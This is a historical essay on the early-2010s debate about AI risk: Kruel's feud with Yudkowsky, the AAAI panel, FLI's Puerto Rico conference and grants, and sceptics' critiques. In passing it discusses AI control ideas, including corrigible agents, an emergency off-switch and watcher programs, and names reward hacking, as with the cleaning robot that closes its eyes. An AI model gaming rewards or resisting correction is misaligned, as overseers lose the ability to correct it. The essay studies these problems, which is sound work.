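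The readers' comments may have done more damage than the questions. Kruel passed on some of the researchers' reactions. One researcher joked about withdrawing permission to publish after seeing the comments. Another remark was, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot." In the third round, a reader complained that people were mocking the interviewees on technical questions the interviewees almost certainly understood better. According to an edit log on LessWrong, one user rewrote the wiki's description of the series to call it "unreflective" and poorly thought out, and Kruel changed it back.

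Kruel reported one success, a professor who told him the subject was important and said he would now work on it. In the third round, Kruel explained that he couldn't judge the technical arguments himself, so he sided with the experts, as he did on climate change. But he thought the institute was doing important work, and he had donated to it a few times.

### A name in a 2013 thread

By 2013 Kruel was writing hostile posts on his own blog, including one about how the institute "brainwashed" people. When he joined a LessWrong discussion where Bensinger was arguing with several critics, Yudkowsky posted a short warning that the user XiXiDu was Alexander Kruel.

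A newer member objected that publishing a dissenter's name was bad manners at best and "crass intimidation" at worst, especially since others were already answering Kruel's arguments well. Yudkowsky replied that Kruel had never asked for anonymity. Kruel's LessWrong profile and blog both gave his real name. Yudkowsky, who dismissed Kruel and Loosemore in insulting terms, said he had not wanted Bensinger to mistake them for typical AI researchers or philosophers and lose heart.

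Yudkowsky was right that he had revealed no secret, but a warning that consists only of a name marks somebody as an enemy without giving newcomers a reason. The member who had objected accepted his explanation and suggested a private message instead. Another member had proposed saying, in such cases, that people had already presented similar arguments to this person without convincing him, and that readers should think carefully before spending much time on him. That wording would have given the same advice without insulting him.

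Bensinger did not need the warning. He knew who Kruel was and had provoked the discussion on purpose, because basic disputes like this one forced him to turn his assumptions into arguments.

### The truce of November 2014

About two days after the xkcd comic appeared, Kruel offered to stop. He said he hated the fight and had never deliberately misrepresented anyone, but had written many posts in a hurry. He also said he would put a statement from MIRI, of almost any length and content, at the top of any of his blog posts.

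Luke Muehlhauser was reluctant to accept. He described Kruel's criticism as a mix of fairly reasonable points, deliberate straw men and embarrassing things Yudkowsky had written at 16. He said he mostly wished Kruel would be more consistently constructive, like many of MIRI's other critics. He had hesitated to say even this because he didn't want Kruel to feel obliged to defend himself again.

Yudkowsky offered Kruel two options. Kruel could put a notice on all his posts saying that he regretted them and that Yudkowsky was "a decent and honest person with no ill intent", and Yudkowsky would then start afresh with him. Or Kruel could delete his site and never mention MIRI or Yudkowsky again, and Yudkowsky would not mention him either. If Kruel did neither, Yudkowsky would feel free to tell people about Kruel's "one-sided vendetta". One reader compared the notice to the self-criticism that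 Stalin demanded.

Kruel kept his site online, most of which was about other subjects, such as photography and mathematics. He had already removed a page of Yudkowsky's quotations and a post about Yudkowsky's personality, and had apologized for both. He then removed many more posts, took the names of Yudkowsky, MIRI and LessWrong out of others, and put a slightly altered version of the notice on his "about" page. Yudkowsky said he had no time to check all this, but would take it as a possible sign of good faith and would not speak ill of Kruel unless something went wrong.

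Kruel had not conceded anything about AI. A reader noticed that he did not seem to have changed his mind on any factual point. Kruel said he was willing to delete posts because they offended people, could have been written more carefully and might contain accidental misrepresentations, not because their arguments were necessarily wrong.

The quotations had done some harm. A doctoral student in applied ethics wrote that people who did not know of Yudkowsky had advised against citing him after looking him up and eventually finding "some crazy quotes". The student had lost a month or two finding ways to use Yudkowsky's ideas without naming him. The student later qualified this, saying that part of the extra work came from having to relate the thesis to another philosopher. Kruel's defenders could also say that the words were Yudkowsky's own. Kruel disputed that the quotations were mostly teenage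 writing, saying that only two were older than 2004.

Other readers were grateful to Kruel. One newcomer had been rather dazzled by LessWrong until Kruel's posts made him check its claims more carefully. He stayed, and it reassured him that the forum had never banned such a loud critic.

### Deletion, status and supporters

Kruel was afraid to delete his posts because, as he told one opponent, people could then claim forever that they had contained all kinds of horrible things. He also wondered whether removing his page on the basilisk would make readers think he now believed in it. RationalWiki's editors had drawn that conclusion about LessWrong. Yudkowsky's experience in 2010 illustrates how deleting a text can hurt the person who deletes it as much as the author, because it removes the evidence that would correct a rumour about the text.

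Several readers advised MIRI to ignore Kruel's offer because answering him would treat him as an equal. One argued that "high status entities" do not need to reply to low-status ones. But Muehlhauser had agreed to much the same arrangement in 2012, when Karnofsky printed Muehlhauser's response at the top of his critique. Status was probably not the only reason to treat the two critics differently. Karnofsky had influence over donors, but he had also written one careful critique, while Kruel's posts mixed arguments with ridicule. Status was still a poor reason, because readers who found Kruel's blog through a search engine did not know his standing on LessWrong and would see only his side.

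Supporters were often harsher than the institute's staff, as they had been in the comments on Ben Goertzel's blog. Muehlhauser was milder than most of MIRI's defenders in 2014, and Bensinger found Kruel useful to argue with. Yudkowsky was the exception. He insulted Roko and named Kruel himself, and members of a forum may well think such behavior is acceptable when its founder does it.

Kruel said that many of his posts were direct replies to personal attacks by LessWrong members. If so, a truce with MIRI alone could not end the dispute, and Yudkowsky said he controlled nobody but himself. Kruel therefore made a separate agreement with one of his fiercest opponents on the forum. At this man's request, Kruel removed one post and changed "brainwash" to "convince" in the title of another, and the man promised not to discuss him again.

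## What did the Puerto Rico conference and the grants after it achieve?

Alexander Kruel had questioned AI researchers one at a time by email and posted their answers on LessWrong, where readers criticised them in detail. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), by contrast, brought researchers together in Puerto Rico for a long weekend, kept reporters out, and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. Within two weeks FLI had published an open letter that thousands of people would sign, and Elon Musk had given it $10 million for research. But at least one leading sceptic had begun to change his mind before he arrived.

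### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, had held its own inquiry six years earlier. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then AAAI's president, set up a panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the chairs, and none were from the Singularity Institute or FHI.

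The panellists talked by email and phone for several months and met at Asilomar, in California, in February 2009. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA. The chairs liked the association but pointed out that the biologists had an urgent problem and had recently paused some of their work, while AI researchers openly called their own progress disappointing.

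Horvitz and Selman's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. One of the panel's three groups reviewed these fears and suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The other two groups dealt with nearer-term problems, such as privacy, criminal uses of AI, legal liability, and machines that act as if they had feelings.

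Horvitz and Selman did not explain why the scientists felt comfortable. The closest they came to giving a reason was mentioning the slow pace of research. They named Ray Kurzweil and Isaac Asimov and mentioned popular novels and films, but nobody at the Singularity Institute or FHI, so the panel may never have examined the institute's argument. A LessWrong user who later came across the report looked for a published justification and found none. If the experts had the strong counterarguments that Holden Karnofsky long imagined, this panel was one of their best opportunities to state them, though the interim summary may have left a lot out.

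The panellists did agree that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that technical work could show how likely one was. A researcher could therefore reject the institute's forecast but still support some of the work it wanted. FLI's open letter later depended on this overlap.

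In 2014 Horvitz started a long-running project at Stanford on the effects of AI, which *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces back to the panel. AI researchers therefore had a permanent project of their own before the Puerto Rico conference, so FLI cannot take all the credit for their interest in the subject.

### How FLI set up the conference

FLI held its conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The title doesn't mention danger. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the programme and the ground rules. FLI did not make the conference public until it was over, which protected both researchers who discussed the risk, since they could look unserious to their colleagues, and those who dismissed it, since they could be mocked as Kruel's interviewees were.

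The scientific organizing committee had eleven members, nine of them from AI. They included both chairs of the AAAI panel, the three founders of DeepMind, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. The physicist Max Tegmark was the only FLI founder on the committee, and none of its members came from MIRI or FHI. Well-known AI researchers therefore vouched for the conference, although its money and organizational support came from Jaan Tallinn, FLI and the Cambridge centre CSER, who already believed in the danger.

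After a morning of overview talks, the programme had four sessions of about three hours each. The first was on economics. The second, on Sunday morning, covered how and when people might create human-level AI, and FLI told speakers to leave questions about machines' goals and ethics until the afternoon. The third, that afternoon, was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The fourth, on Monday, was on law. In the afternoons, people had more than two hours for lunchtime walks or discussions on the beach.

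Earlier exchanges had suffered because critics of the Singularity Institute often encountered its whole argument at once, including the claim that their own work would probably kill everyone. The order of topics in San Juan let them first discuss when human-level AI might arrive, without taking a position on whether it would be dangerous.

MIRI had a small part in the formal programme. Nick Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave the talks on the intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky sat on the panel afterwards with Shane Legg of DeepMind, the roboticist Murray Shanahan, and Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist who had popularized the idea of a singularity. Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's old opponent, was on the economics panel.

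Confidentiality may have helped people speak freely at the conference, but it also makes the conference hard to assess, because outsiders can't compare what a participant said on Friday evening with what he said on Monday. The slides that speakers agreed to publish are the best evidence from the weekend itself.

### Who came and who stayed away

FLI's *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet of short biographies, lists 77 participants. The group photograph includes a few more, such as the writer Sam Harris. According to the biographies, 19 participants were founders, staff or members of FLI, MIRI, FHI or CSER. At least 11 worked for Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, including Google's general counsel. The rest included professors, economists, lawyers, philosophers and investors.

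At least eight of the 77 had some record of doubt, though their doubts differed. Five had sat on the AAAI panel: Selman, the philosopher Margaret Boden, and the computer scientists Tom Dietterich, Tom Mitchell and David Parkes. The interim report gives the panel's overall mood, and some of the five may not have shared it. Hanson had publicly rejected a hard takeoff for years. Jacob Steinhardt had argued against MIRI's approach in 2013. Bill Hibbard had once quarrelled with the institute, but he was its research associate by the end of 2012. That leaves perhaps six who had probably doubted the intelligence explosion itself, though others may have had doubts they never published.

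Horvitz and Norvig were on the organizing committee, but neither appears on the attendee list or in the photograph. Twenty of the 25 AAAI panellists are also missing, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni, Sebastian Thrun and Manuela Veloso. Ben Goertzel, Pei Wang and Richard Loosemore, the AGI researchers who had argued longest with the institute and its supporters, are missing too. The list doesn't show who declined an invitation and who never received one, so it would be unfair to say they boycotted the conference.

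The guests were therefore a good sample of influential people in AI, but a poor sample of the institute's most determined critics.

### Why Selman had changed his mind

Selman's slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, are an especially useful source because he had co-chaired the sceptical panel. He recalled that its members had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically.

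Selman's main reason was that machine perception had finally begun to work. For fifty years, researchers had developed planning, search and reasoning methods that needed a description of the world as input. Robots could make little use of these methods because they could not really see or hear. Once a program could recognize objects in a video, it could pass them to an existing planner. Selman also pointed to larger companies, more data and faster computers. The basic ideas behind neural networks dated from the 1980s. Many researchers had given up on them, and he noted that their success had surprised the field.

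He did not credit Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any argument about goals. His opinion seems to have changed because of events in his own laboratory and others, and it had changed before he came to San Juan. He may have left out the effect of books and conversations, since he was explaining the mood of a field rather than his own history. Still, the conference did not cause a change that he was already describing in his slides.

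Selman was not certain that human-level AI was close. He showed a sentence from Etzioni in which a large ball crashed through a table because "it" was made of Styrofoam. A person knows at once that "it" means the table, but Selman did not know whether machines would soon acquire this sort of common sense.

He also saw no consensus on what to do. Biologists in 1975 could contain their experiments physically, but nobody could easily restrict face recognition, which already existed, or the software that drives a car. He thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but he saw more promise in building safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate program that watches over them. His slides called this "Friendly AI by design" and credited Russell. "Friendly AI" was the institute's name for its goal, and it had become respectable enough for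 a Cornell professor to use it and credit a textbook author.

### The open letter

Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, then an FHI research fellow, wrote the first draft of the open letter and the attached research priorities, according to FHI. FLI published both documents shortly after the conference. They reflected many of the views participants had discussed, and more than 5,000 people soon signed the letter, including researchers at DeepMind, Facebook and the AI company Vicarious.

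The letter opens by describing AI's steady progress and huge potential benefits, and calls an end to disease and poverty "not unfathomable". It recommends research that can start now to make AI robust and beneficial, so that AI systems do what people want. The closest it comes to a warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls". It doesn't mention extinction, superintelligence or a hard takeoff, and it gives no dates. The attached priorities do include research on systems that could surpass people at most cognitive tasks, but they also cover unemployment, law and ordinary software errors.

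Sceptics could sign the letter without retracting anything. The AAAI panel had already endorsed research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and the letter cites the panel as a forerunner. Signing also did not require them to judge MIRI or Bostrom's book. Even Karnofsky, whom the conference helped to persuade, did not read the letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. The number of signatures shows that work on AI safety had become acceptable, but it is weak evidence of how many signatories feared a catastrophe.

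Musk drew a stronger conclusion and promised $10 million because of it. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said, as quoted in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). His statement was accurate if "safety" meant everything in the letter. FLI benefited from its vague wording, which attracted people who disagreed with one another and then let a donor see them as a consensus.

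That summer FLI published another open letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The ban was close to the one measure Selman had thought AI researchers could agree on. Economists and business leaders wrote a further letter on AI and the economy, which had more than 1,000 signatures, five of them from Nobel laureates, by the time of FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The report lists the open letters and the grants as the year's main results.

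### What participants said afterwards

FHI was delighted, writing that the kind of research it had been "pushing for so hard" was finally gaining acceptance in the AI community. When FLI announced its grants in July 2015, a new Terminator film was about to open, and Tegmark said the trouble with the Terminator scenario was that it distracted people from the real issues. The 2009 AAAI panel had made a similar complaint about science fiction. By then FLI could use the sceptics' language while raising money for work that MIRI also wanted.

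Yudkowsky came to see the conference as a disaster. In a 2023 interview, he recalled hoping in San Juan that this was the moment "when the powerful people notice", but said it led instead to OpenAI, which Musk, Sam Altman and others launched in December 2015 with a promise to share its research openly. He thought this was close to the worst possible plan, because if nobody knows how to make a powerful AI safe, publishing the designs only lets more people build a dangerous one. Before that interview, he had written on Twitter that the launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation".

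He guessed that Musk had chosen openness because his friends were calling him a Luddite. But Musk had at least discussed the plan with others. Months before the launch, he attended a dinner in Menlo Park, organized by Altman, about starting a new AI laboratory. The guests included Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah, Paul Christiano and Ilya Sutskever. Musk, Christiano and Sutskever had all been in Puerto Rico. The conference may have helped bring them together, but Musk was already warning about AI before he went, and he might well have founded a laboratory anyway.

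LessWrong readers later argued about whether there had been much cooperation to lose. One pointed out that it is harder to get two leading laboratories to slow down than one. This is a good reason to regret OpenAI's founding, though DeepMind would probably have faced other rivals eventually. Another reader replied that OpenAI had cared about safety from the start and had employed Christiano for years. Yudkowsky's complaint is strongest as a warning about whom such a conference can influence. If he is right, the conference did the most harm by influencing a rich man who already agreed that AI was dangerous, rather than any of the sceptics.

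### Musk's $10 million

In January 2015, FLI called for proposals, offering about $6 million in a first round for projects lasting up to three years at universities and other nonprofit institutions (FLI, 2015). It promised confidential review by experts in the relevant fields. Researchers normally applied for money this way, and they did not have to give an opinion about the end of the world. By the end of March, about 300 teams had applied for a total of about $100 million, and FLI invited roughly the best quarter to submit full proposals (FLI, 2015).

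In July FLI chose 37 projects, about one applicant in eight, and planned to give them about $7 million. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later put the total at $6.5 million. The smallest grant was $20,000, while FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists $1.5 million for Bostrom to start a research centre on AI policy with Oxford and Cambridge. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, received $180,000 for workshops, and Anna Salamon received $111,757 to teach rationality to AI researchers.

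Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's grantmaker, added $1,186,000. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded. The grant also removed a restriction created by Musk's payment schedule. His money came in equal parts of $2 million a year, so FLI could not spend all of the third year's money if it funded any project that lasted only one or two years. Open Philanthropy's staff also helped about ten teams rearrange their budgets.

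The grant program gave a critic influence over funding. Amodei, who had argued against MIRI's strategy in 2013, joined the review panel as Open Philanthropy's adviser. He supported 11 proposals that seemed likely to be rejected in the first round. Ten of them advanced, and four won grants. Open Philanthropy thought his presence was probably useful and, with less confidence, that the experience might have increased his interest in AI safety. Letting a critic help choose the research is a stronger form of engagement than replying to him, because he can affect which projects get funded without first winning the argument.

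FLI was still run by volunteers, and this caused problems for applicants. Some did not know which kinds of research were eligible, or whether to ask their universities to accept FLI's 15 per cent limit on overheads. FLI also told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 had a better chance. Several applicants thought about withdrawing because applying seemed like too much work for the money. Some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between the rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why deep learning was under-represented. This gap was unfortunate because Selman had named deep learning as one of the reasons researchers were taking the subject seriously.

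The organizers were also close to some of the winners. Dewey, who helped FLI run the competition, worked for FHI, whose director got the largest grant. Open Philanthropy thought the panel had judged proposals on their quality, without favouring either ordinary academics or people already in AI safety. This is reassuring, but Open Philanthropy was not a neutral observer, and its staff disclosed that they had friends among the applicants.

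### Which recipients were new

At least five members of the sceptical AAAI panel won grants in 2015: Veloso, Dietterich, Parkes, Selman and the computer scientist Michael Wellman. Two of them, Veloso and Wellman, had not attended the Puerto Rico conference. Veloso worked on mobile service robots and proposed to make them explain their decisions. Dietterich wanted machines to notice when they faced a situation their designers had not anticipated, and then to act cautiously or ask a person for help. Selman planned to use the theory of computation to study whether progress would speed up further once AI reached human level, which was close to the technical work that some panellists had wanted in 2009. Veloso and Dietterich joined Tegmark on NPR that summer to discuss the programme, according to FLI's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015). FLI announced that another panellist, Peter Stone, received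 $200,000 in a later round.

The 2009 panel had wanted to reassure outsiders, but six years later at least five of its members were taking part in a safety programme alongside MIRI. Accepting a grant does not show that a panellist had changed their mind about an intelligence explosion, because a robot that explains itself is useful whether or not machines ever become superhuman.

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, received $69,000 for a meeting in Washington on AI and jobs. He complained in his proposal about "typically-alarmist" media accounts, so FLI was evidently willing to fund people who objected to alarmism. Other grant recipients planned to prove that certain reasoning programs were correct, teach machines to make moral judgements, or study who is legally responsible when an autonomous machine causes harm.

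FLI funded both sides of a dispute that Goertzel and Muehlhauser had never settled. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received money for simple mathematical models of safe agents, including "corrigible" ones that do not resist their programmers' attempts to correct them. Another team planned to write software for agents that prove their own modifications safe. FLI also funded IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory that dismissed this whole approach. IDSIA wrote in its proposal that mathematical proofs about self-improving machines required such unrealistic assumptions that they were "not proving much at all".

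IDSIA wanted to build a machine that changes itself in small, reversible steps, keeps the changes that experience supports, and learns under pressure to stay within limits. Goertzel and Wang had also wanted to raise machines through experience. This approach does not solve the usual problem that a capable machine might behave well only while people can correct it. In 2012 the two sides could only tell each other that their intuitions differed. Three years later both had money to test their ideas without first having to convince each other.

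Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) assesses the grants cautiously. Daniel Dewey, who had by then joined Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising and would probably not have happened without the programme. But eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism community who might have done similar work anyway, and at least some of six policy projects might also have gone ahead without the programme.

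Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that researchers were describing their existing work as safety research to get the money. The breadth of the open letter, which had made it easy for sceptics to sign, also made this easy. If "robust and beneficial" covers nearly every way of making software more reliable, many computer scientists can apply without changing what they do.

FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers that grantees had published and 87 workshops they had organized or attended. These figures show that many researchers came across the subject, but attending a workshop takes little effort. Many of the three-year projects had only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost, so it would be unreasonable to expect each to start a new line of research.

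### MIRI's workshops

MIRI brought researchers in through its own workshops, where mathematicians and computer scientists worked on its problems, such as how a program can reason about programs like itself. According to the biographies FLI printed for the conference, Muehlhauser had organized many of these workshops, and participants had come from Stanford, Harvard, Cambridge, MIT, Berkeley, Princeton and Google.

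This impressive list of employers doesn't show what the participants believed before they came. Anyone who spends several days on the mathematics of Friendly AI probably already thinks the problem is worth solving. János Kramár, for example, had been a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute in 2010. He organized two MIRIx workshops in Boston in 2014, then joined FLI and helped organize the conference. The workshops gave people like him, who were already persuaded, something useful to do.

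A sceptic could attend FLI's conference without accepting MIRI's premises, and apply for a grant without working on MIRI's mathematics, but could also go home and carry on much as before. MIRI's workshops required more of participants and so probably reached fewer of the unconvinced. FLI's approach was much closer than MIRI's to the outreach to machine learning researchers that Karnofsky had urged MIRI to do in 2013.

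### From the grants to "Concrete Problems"

AI Impacts, which tries to forecast the development of AI, received a grant of $49,310. Together with $8,700 from FHI, this was enough to employ a part-time researcher until September 2016. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, already worked at MIRI, so the grant kept an existing project going rather than recruiting a newcomer.

Steinhardt's case is better evidence of a wider effect. The programme supported a workshop he ran in 2016 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. Open Philanthropy, which also employed him as an adviser, thought the workshop had helped the field grow. The workshop put safety on the agenda of an event that machine learning researchers were attending anyway.

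An official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued for including language like FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell could influence government funders more than it had expected.

Christiano's grant was for work on a machine whose behaviour depends on what a human operator would have done in its place. He later helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, a method with a similar aim. But he was already thinking about these problems before the grant, and the similarity alone does not show that FLI's money led to his later work.

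He also wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published in June 2016, with Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, John Schulman and Dan Mané. The paper describes accidents that a badly designed machine might cause, mostly using the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because its goal mentions only dirt. If its makers reward it for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes. It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying new methods, or behave dangerously in a factory after learning its job in an office. The remaining problem is how to supervise it when people have too little time to check everything it does. The paper proposes experiments on each problem and argues that people can discuss them without invoking superintelligence.

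FLI had some influence on the paper. An FLI grant supported Christiano, according to the acknowledgements. Amodei had spent part of 2015 reading FLI's grant applications, several of which dealt with related questions, such as how a program should behave when conditions differ from those it learned in. Steinhardt had attended the Puerto Rico conference. The letter and the grants had also made it easier to publish on the subject without seeming to endorse MIRI.

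But these people had other reasons to write it. Amodei and Steinhardt were discussing AI safety with MIRI in 2013, before FLI existed, and Open Philanthropy was already consulting them. Several of the authors worked at Google, which could easily pay for a paper like this. FLI probably made it a little easier to write and much easier for other researchers to take seriously.

The paper may owe just as much to the earlier arguments. In 2013 Amodei and Steinhardt had told Yudkowsky that they found his smiley-face example implausible. Three years later they warned about the same basic failure, in which a machine earns its reward without doing what its makers wanted, but their example was a cleaning robot that closes its eyes. An AI researcher could build a simple version of that robot and test whether it behaved that way.

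## Which prominent sceptics stayed opposed, and did publicity harden them?

FLI kept reporters out of its conference in Puerto Rico, but most people heard about AI risk from the press. In 2014 Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned of the danger, and over the next two years several well-known experts publicly disagreed with them. Most of these sceptics stayed opposed. Some said the headlines had provoked them to speak, but there is much less evidence that the headlines made them more sceptical.

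At least one AI researcher, Dechter, had dismissed the danger before either warning. In a January 2013 article, Huw Price argued that people could in principle work out and copy the tricks evolution used to make intelligence, because those tricks are in our brains. He granted that biology might have reached some maximum, or that the brain might be too hard to understand for a long time, but asked whether readers would bet their grandchildren on it. Dechter chose to answer this passage rather than explain his general view, which Price called optimism and Dechter called pessimism. Dechter's best argument was his own experience of trying to build an AI. That is good evidence about the next few years, but Price was asking how sure anyone could be about the next few generations.

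### Brooks and Searle on evil machines

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, replied to the new warnings in a November 2014 Robohub article, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*. He told readers to relax because malevolent AI was probably centuries away.

Brooks argued that people were mistaking progress in one part of AI for progress in all of it. Deep learning could pick out pictures of cats, but it did not give a machine any idea of what a cat is, or any goals. He thought the Roomba might have more volition than any other robot. It detects dirt rattling in its suction system and circles until the noise dies down, but it treats a person like any other obstacle and has no concept of a house. To harm people deliberately, a machine would have to understand the world, handle objects better than people do, and know people well enough to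 outwit them. Brooks thought each of these was much harder than getting a winged aircraft to land on a branch. Engineers had only recently managed that, after a century of flight, and they had to work out the equations as well as use faster computers.

Despite his title, Brooks's argument differed from Holden Karnofsky's argument about tool AI. Karnofsky thought developers could choose to build a tool instead of an agent, whereas Brooks thought nobody knew how to build the agent.

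The philosopher John Searle made a more radical objection in a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, was not conscious of anything, so in Searle's view it did not literally play chess. He argued that an unconscious machine also has no real beliefs or desires, so it cannot decide for itself to destroy anyone. A person could program robots to kill, but the motive would be that person's.

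In January 2015, MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* answered both men. MIRI agreed with Brooks that faster computers would not produce intelligence by themselves, but said this was an objection to Ray Kurzweil, not to Bostrom. In a 2013 survey, the most cited AI researchers had given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, and Bostrom thought they gave too little weight to later dates. Searle, who had read Bostrom's book, still told his readers that it predicted such machines "soon".

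MIRI also pointed out an inconsistency in Brooks's argument. He cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 predictions about AI to show that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, but then said confidently that it was very far away. Sotala commented that the study was a reason to avoid confidence in either direction. MIRI added that a distant danger might still need early work. If AGI were 200 years away and safe AGI 250 years away, people would have only unsafe AGI for 50 years.

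To answer Searle, MIRI imagined a person trapped on a giant chessboard with a robotic knight that could crush him, controlled by Deep Blue. He needs to know which moves Deep Blue tends to make, whether or not it is really playing chess. In 2012 faulty trading software, acting without malice, cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Stuart Russell had made the same point more formally in a reply to Brooks and others. If a machine controls n quantities but its objective depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n, it will often push the others to extreme values, because nothing in the objective discourages this and doing so may slightly improve the k that count. If people care about one of the quantities left out, the result may be terrible for them.

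This means Searle's argument is no reason to feel safe. It only partly answers Brooks, because even an indifferent machine would have to understand people to defeat them. The remaining disagreement between Brooks and MIRI is mostly about timing, and some of Brooks's reasons look weaker now. He wrote that deep learning does not help a machine explain how it knows something or work out what would follow if it were false, but language models, which are trained by deep learning, now do both.

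### Davis on power and morality

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote a more careful criticism. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) called the opening chapters of Bostrom's book the best survey of their subject he had seen, but argued against most of the rest.

Davis doubted that much greater intelligence would bring much greater power. He argued that a slower machine can do everything a machine ten times as fast can, given ten times as long. He added that brains had grown enormously during evolution before humans appeared, without a matching gain in power. Bostrom compared people facing a superintelligence to mice facing people, but Davis asked whether they might be more like mice facing an elephant.

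Davis also thought Bostrom had exaggerated the difficulty of giving a machine morals. Bostrom feared an AI that could manipulate people, but Davis argued that a good manipulator has to understand what people consider right and wrong. He could not see the technical obstacle to making a machine with that understanding behave accordingly. He suggested choosing a list of admirable people who were already dead, so that the AI could not change their preferences, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Bill Hibbard proposed a similar safeguard the same year.

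Davis proposed putting a sealed device inside the machine that, in an emergency, would respond to a signal by cutting the power or setting off a small grenade. He was also willing to consider rules that stopped AI research far short of human intelligence, which made him more cautious on this point than many people who feared superintelligence. He objected to Bostrom's assumption that superintelligence was coming whatever anyone did.

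MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, published in February 2015, called Ernest Davis's review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* one of the more substantive critiques of MIRI's core assumptions. It also said that Davis had exaggerated Bostrom's claims, since Bostrom never wrote that an AI would be omnipotent and offered his equations only as illustrations. But a reader with little connection to MIRI or FHI thought that Davis had not significantly misrepresented the book (*Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence*).

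MIRI's best reply to Davis concerned speed. A machine that thinks a million times as fast as a person could do more than 2,700 years' worth of thinking in a day. Davis was right that speed only saves time, but saving that much time could decide a conflict. MIRI admitted that fast thinking would help much less with discoveries that have to wait for equipment, such as a particle accelerator.

On morality, MIRI repeated its answer to Richard Loosemore, that a machine can understand people's values without adopting them. It added that programmers would find progress in ethics harder to judge than progress in vision, because people disagree so much about ethics. Its response to Davis's sealed off-switch was weaker, mentioning only in passing that the switch would need other safeguards. Many readers would probably have found the switch his most convincing suggestion, so it deserved a fuller answer.

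None of this changed Davis's mind much. In August 2019 he told an interviewer, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, that the chance of autonomous AI becoming a major problem for humanity within two hundred years was below 1 in 100. He was far more worried about people misusing AI. The interviewer brought up an argument from MIRI's reply, that somebody sent back a thousand years with modern knowledge could gain great power. Davis said he had missed it or forgotten it. He thought that if a genius from 2019 turned up in a Neolithic village, the villagers could simply kill him. The two scenarios differ mainly in that MIRI's traveller could take any modern technology he liked.

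Davis said that startling progress in machine understanding might change his mind, such as a program that could read a story or watch a film and answer questions about it. AI models can now do this. He said such progress would shorten his forecast and make the safety problem harder. He might also change his mind if some kinds of AI were found to inherently turn towards purposes of their own, which he considered wildly unlikely but not unimaginable. He would also reconsider if people started developing such systems uncontrollably.

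### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the sceptics' most famous remark in February 2015. He told Splinter, in *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might settle Mars in a few hundred years and overcrowd it, causing real suffering, but nobody could do anything productive about it now.

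Ng had a technical reason for thinking human-level AI was far away. Translation programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel Chinese and English text in the world, more than any person could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people did. He concluded that humans learn in a very different way and that AI would need significantly different algorithms. He said dangerous AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, but "I don't know how to productively work on that". He was more worried that machines would displace workers faster than industrialization had.

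MIRI's point about 200 and 250 years, published a month earlier, also weakens the comparison with Mars. How far off a problem is matters less than whether people will have time to solve it once they can see it coming. Overpopulation is slow and visible, so settlers on Mars would have decades to respond, whereas the people worried about AI feared a danger that might become obvious only when it was too late. Ng had a better case when he said that he did not know what to work on. In early 2015 researchers had few specific problems to choose from, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) was an attempt to supply some.

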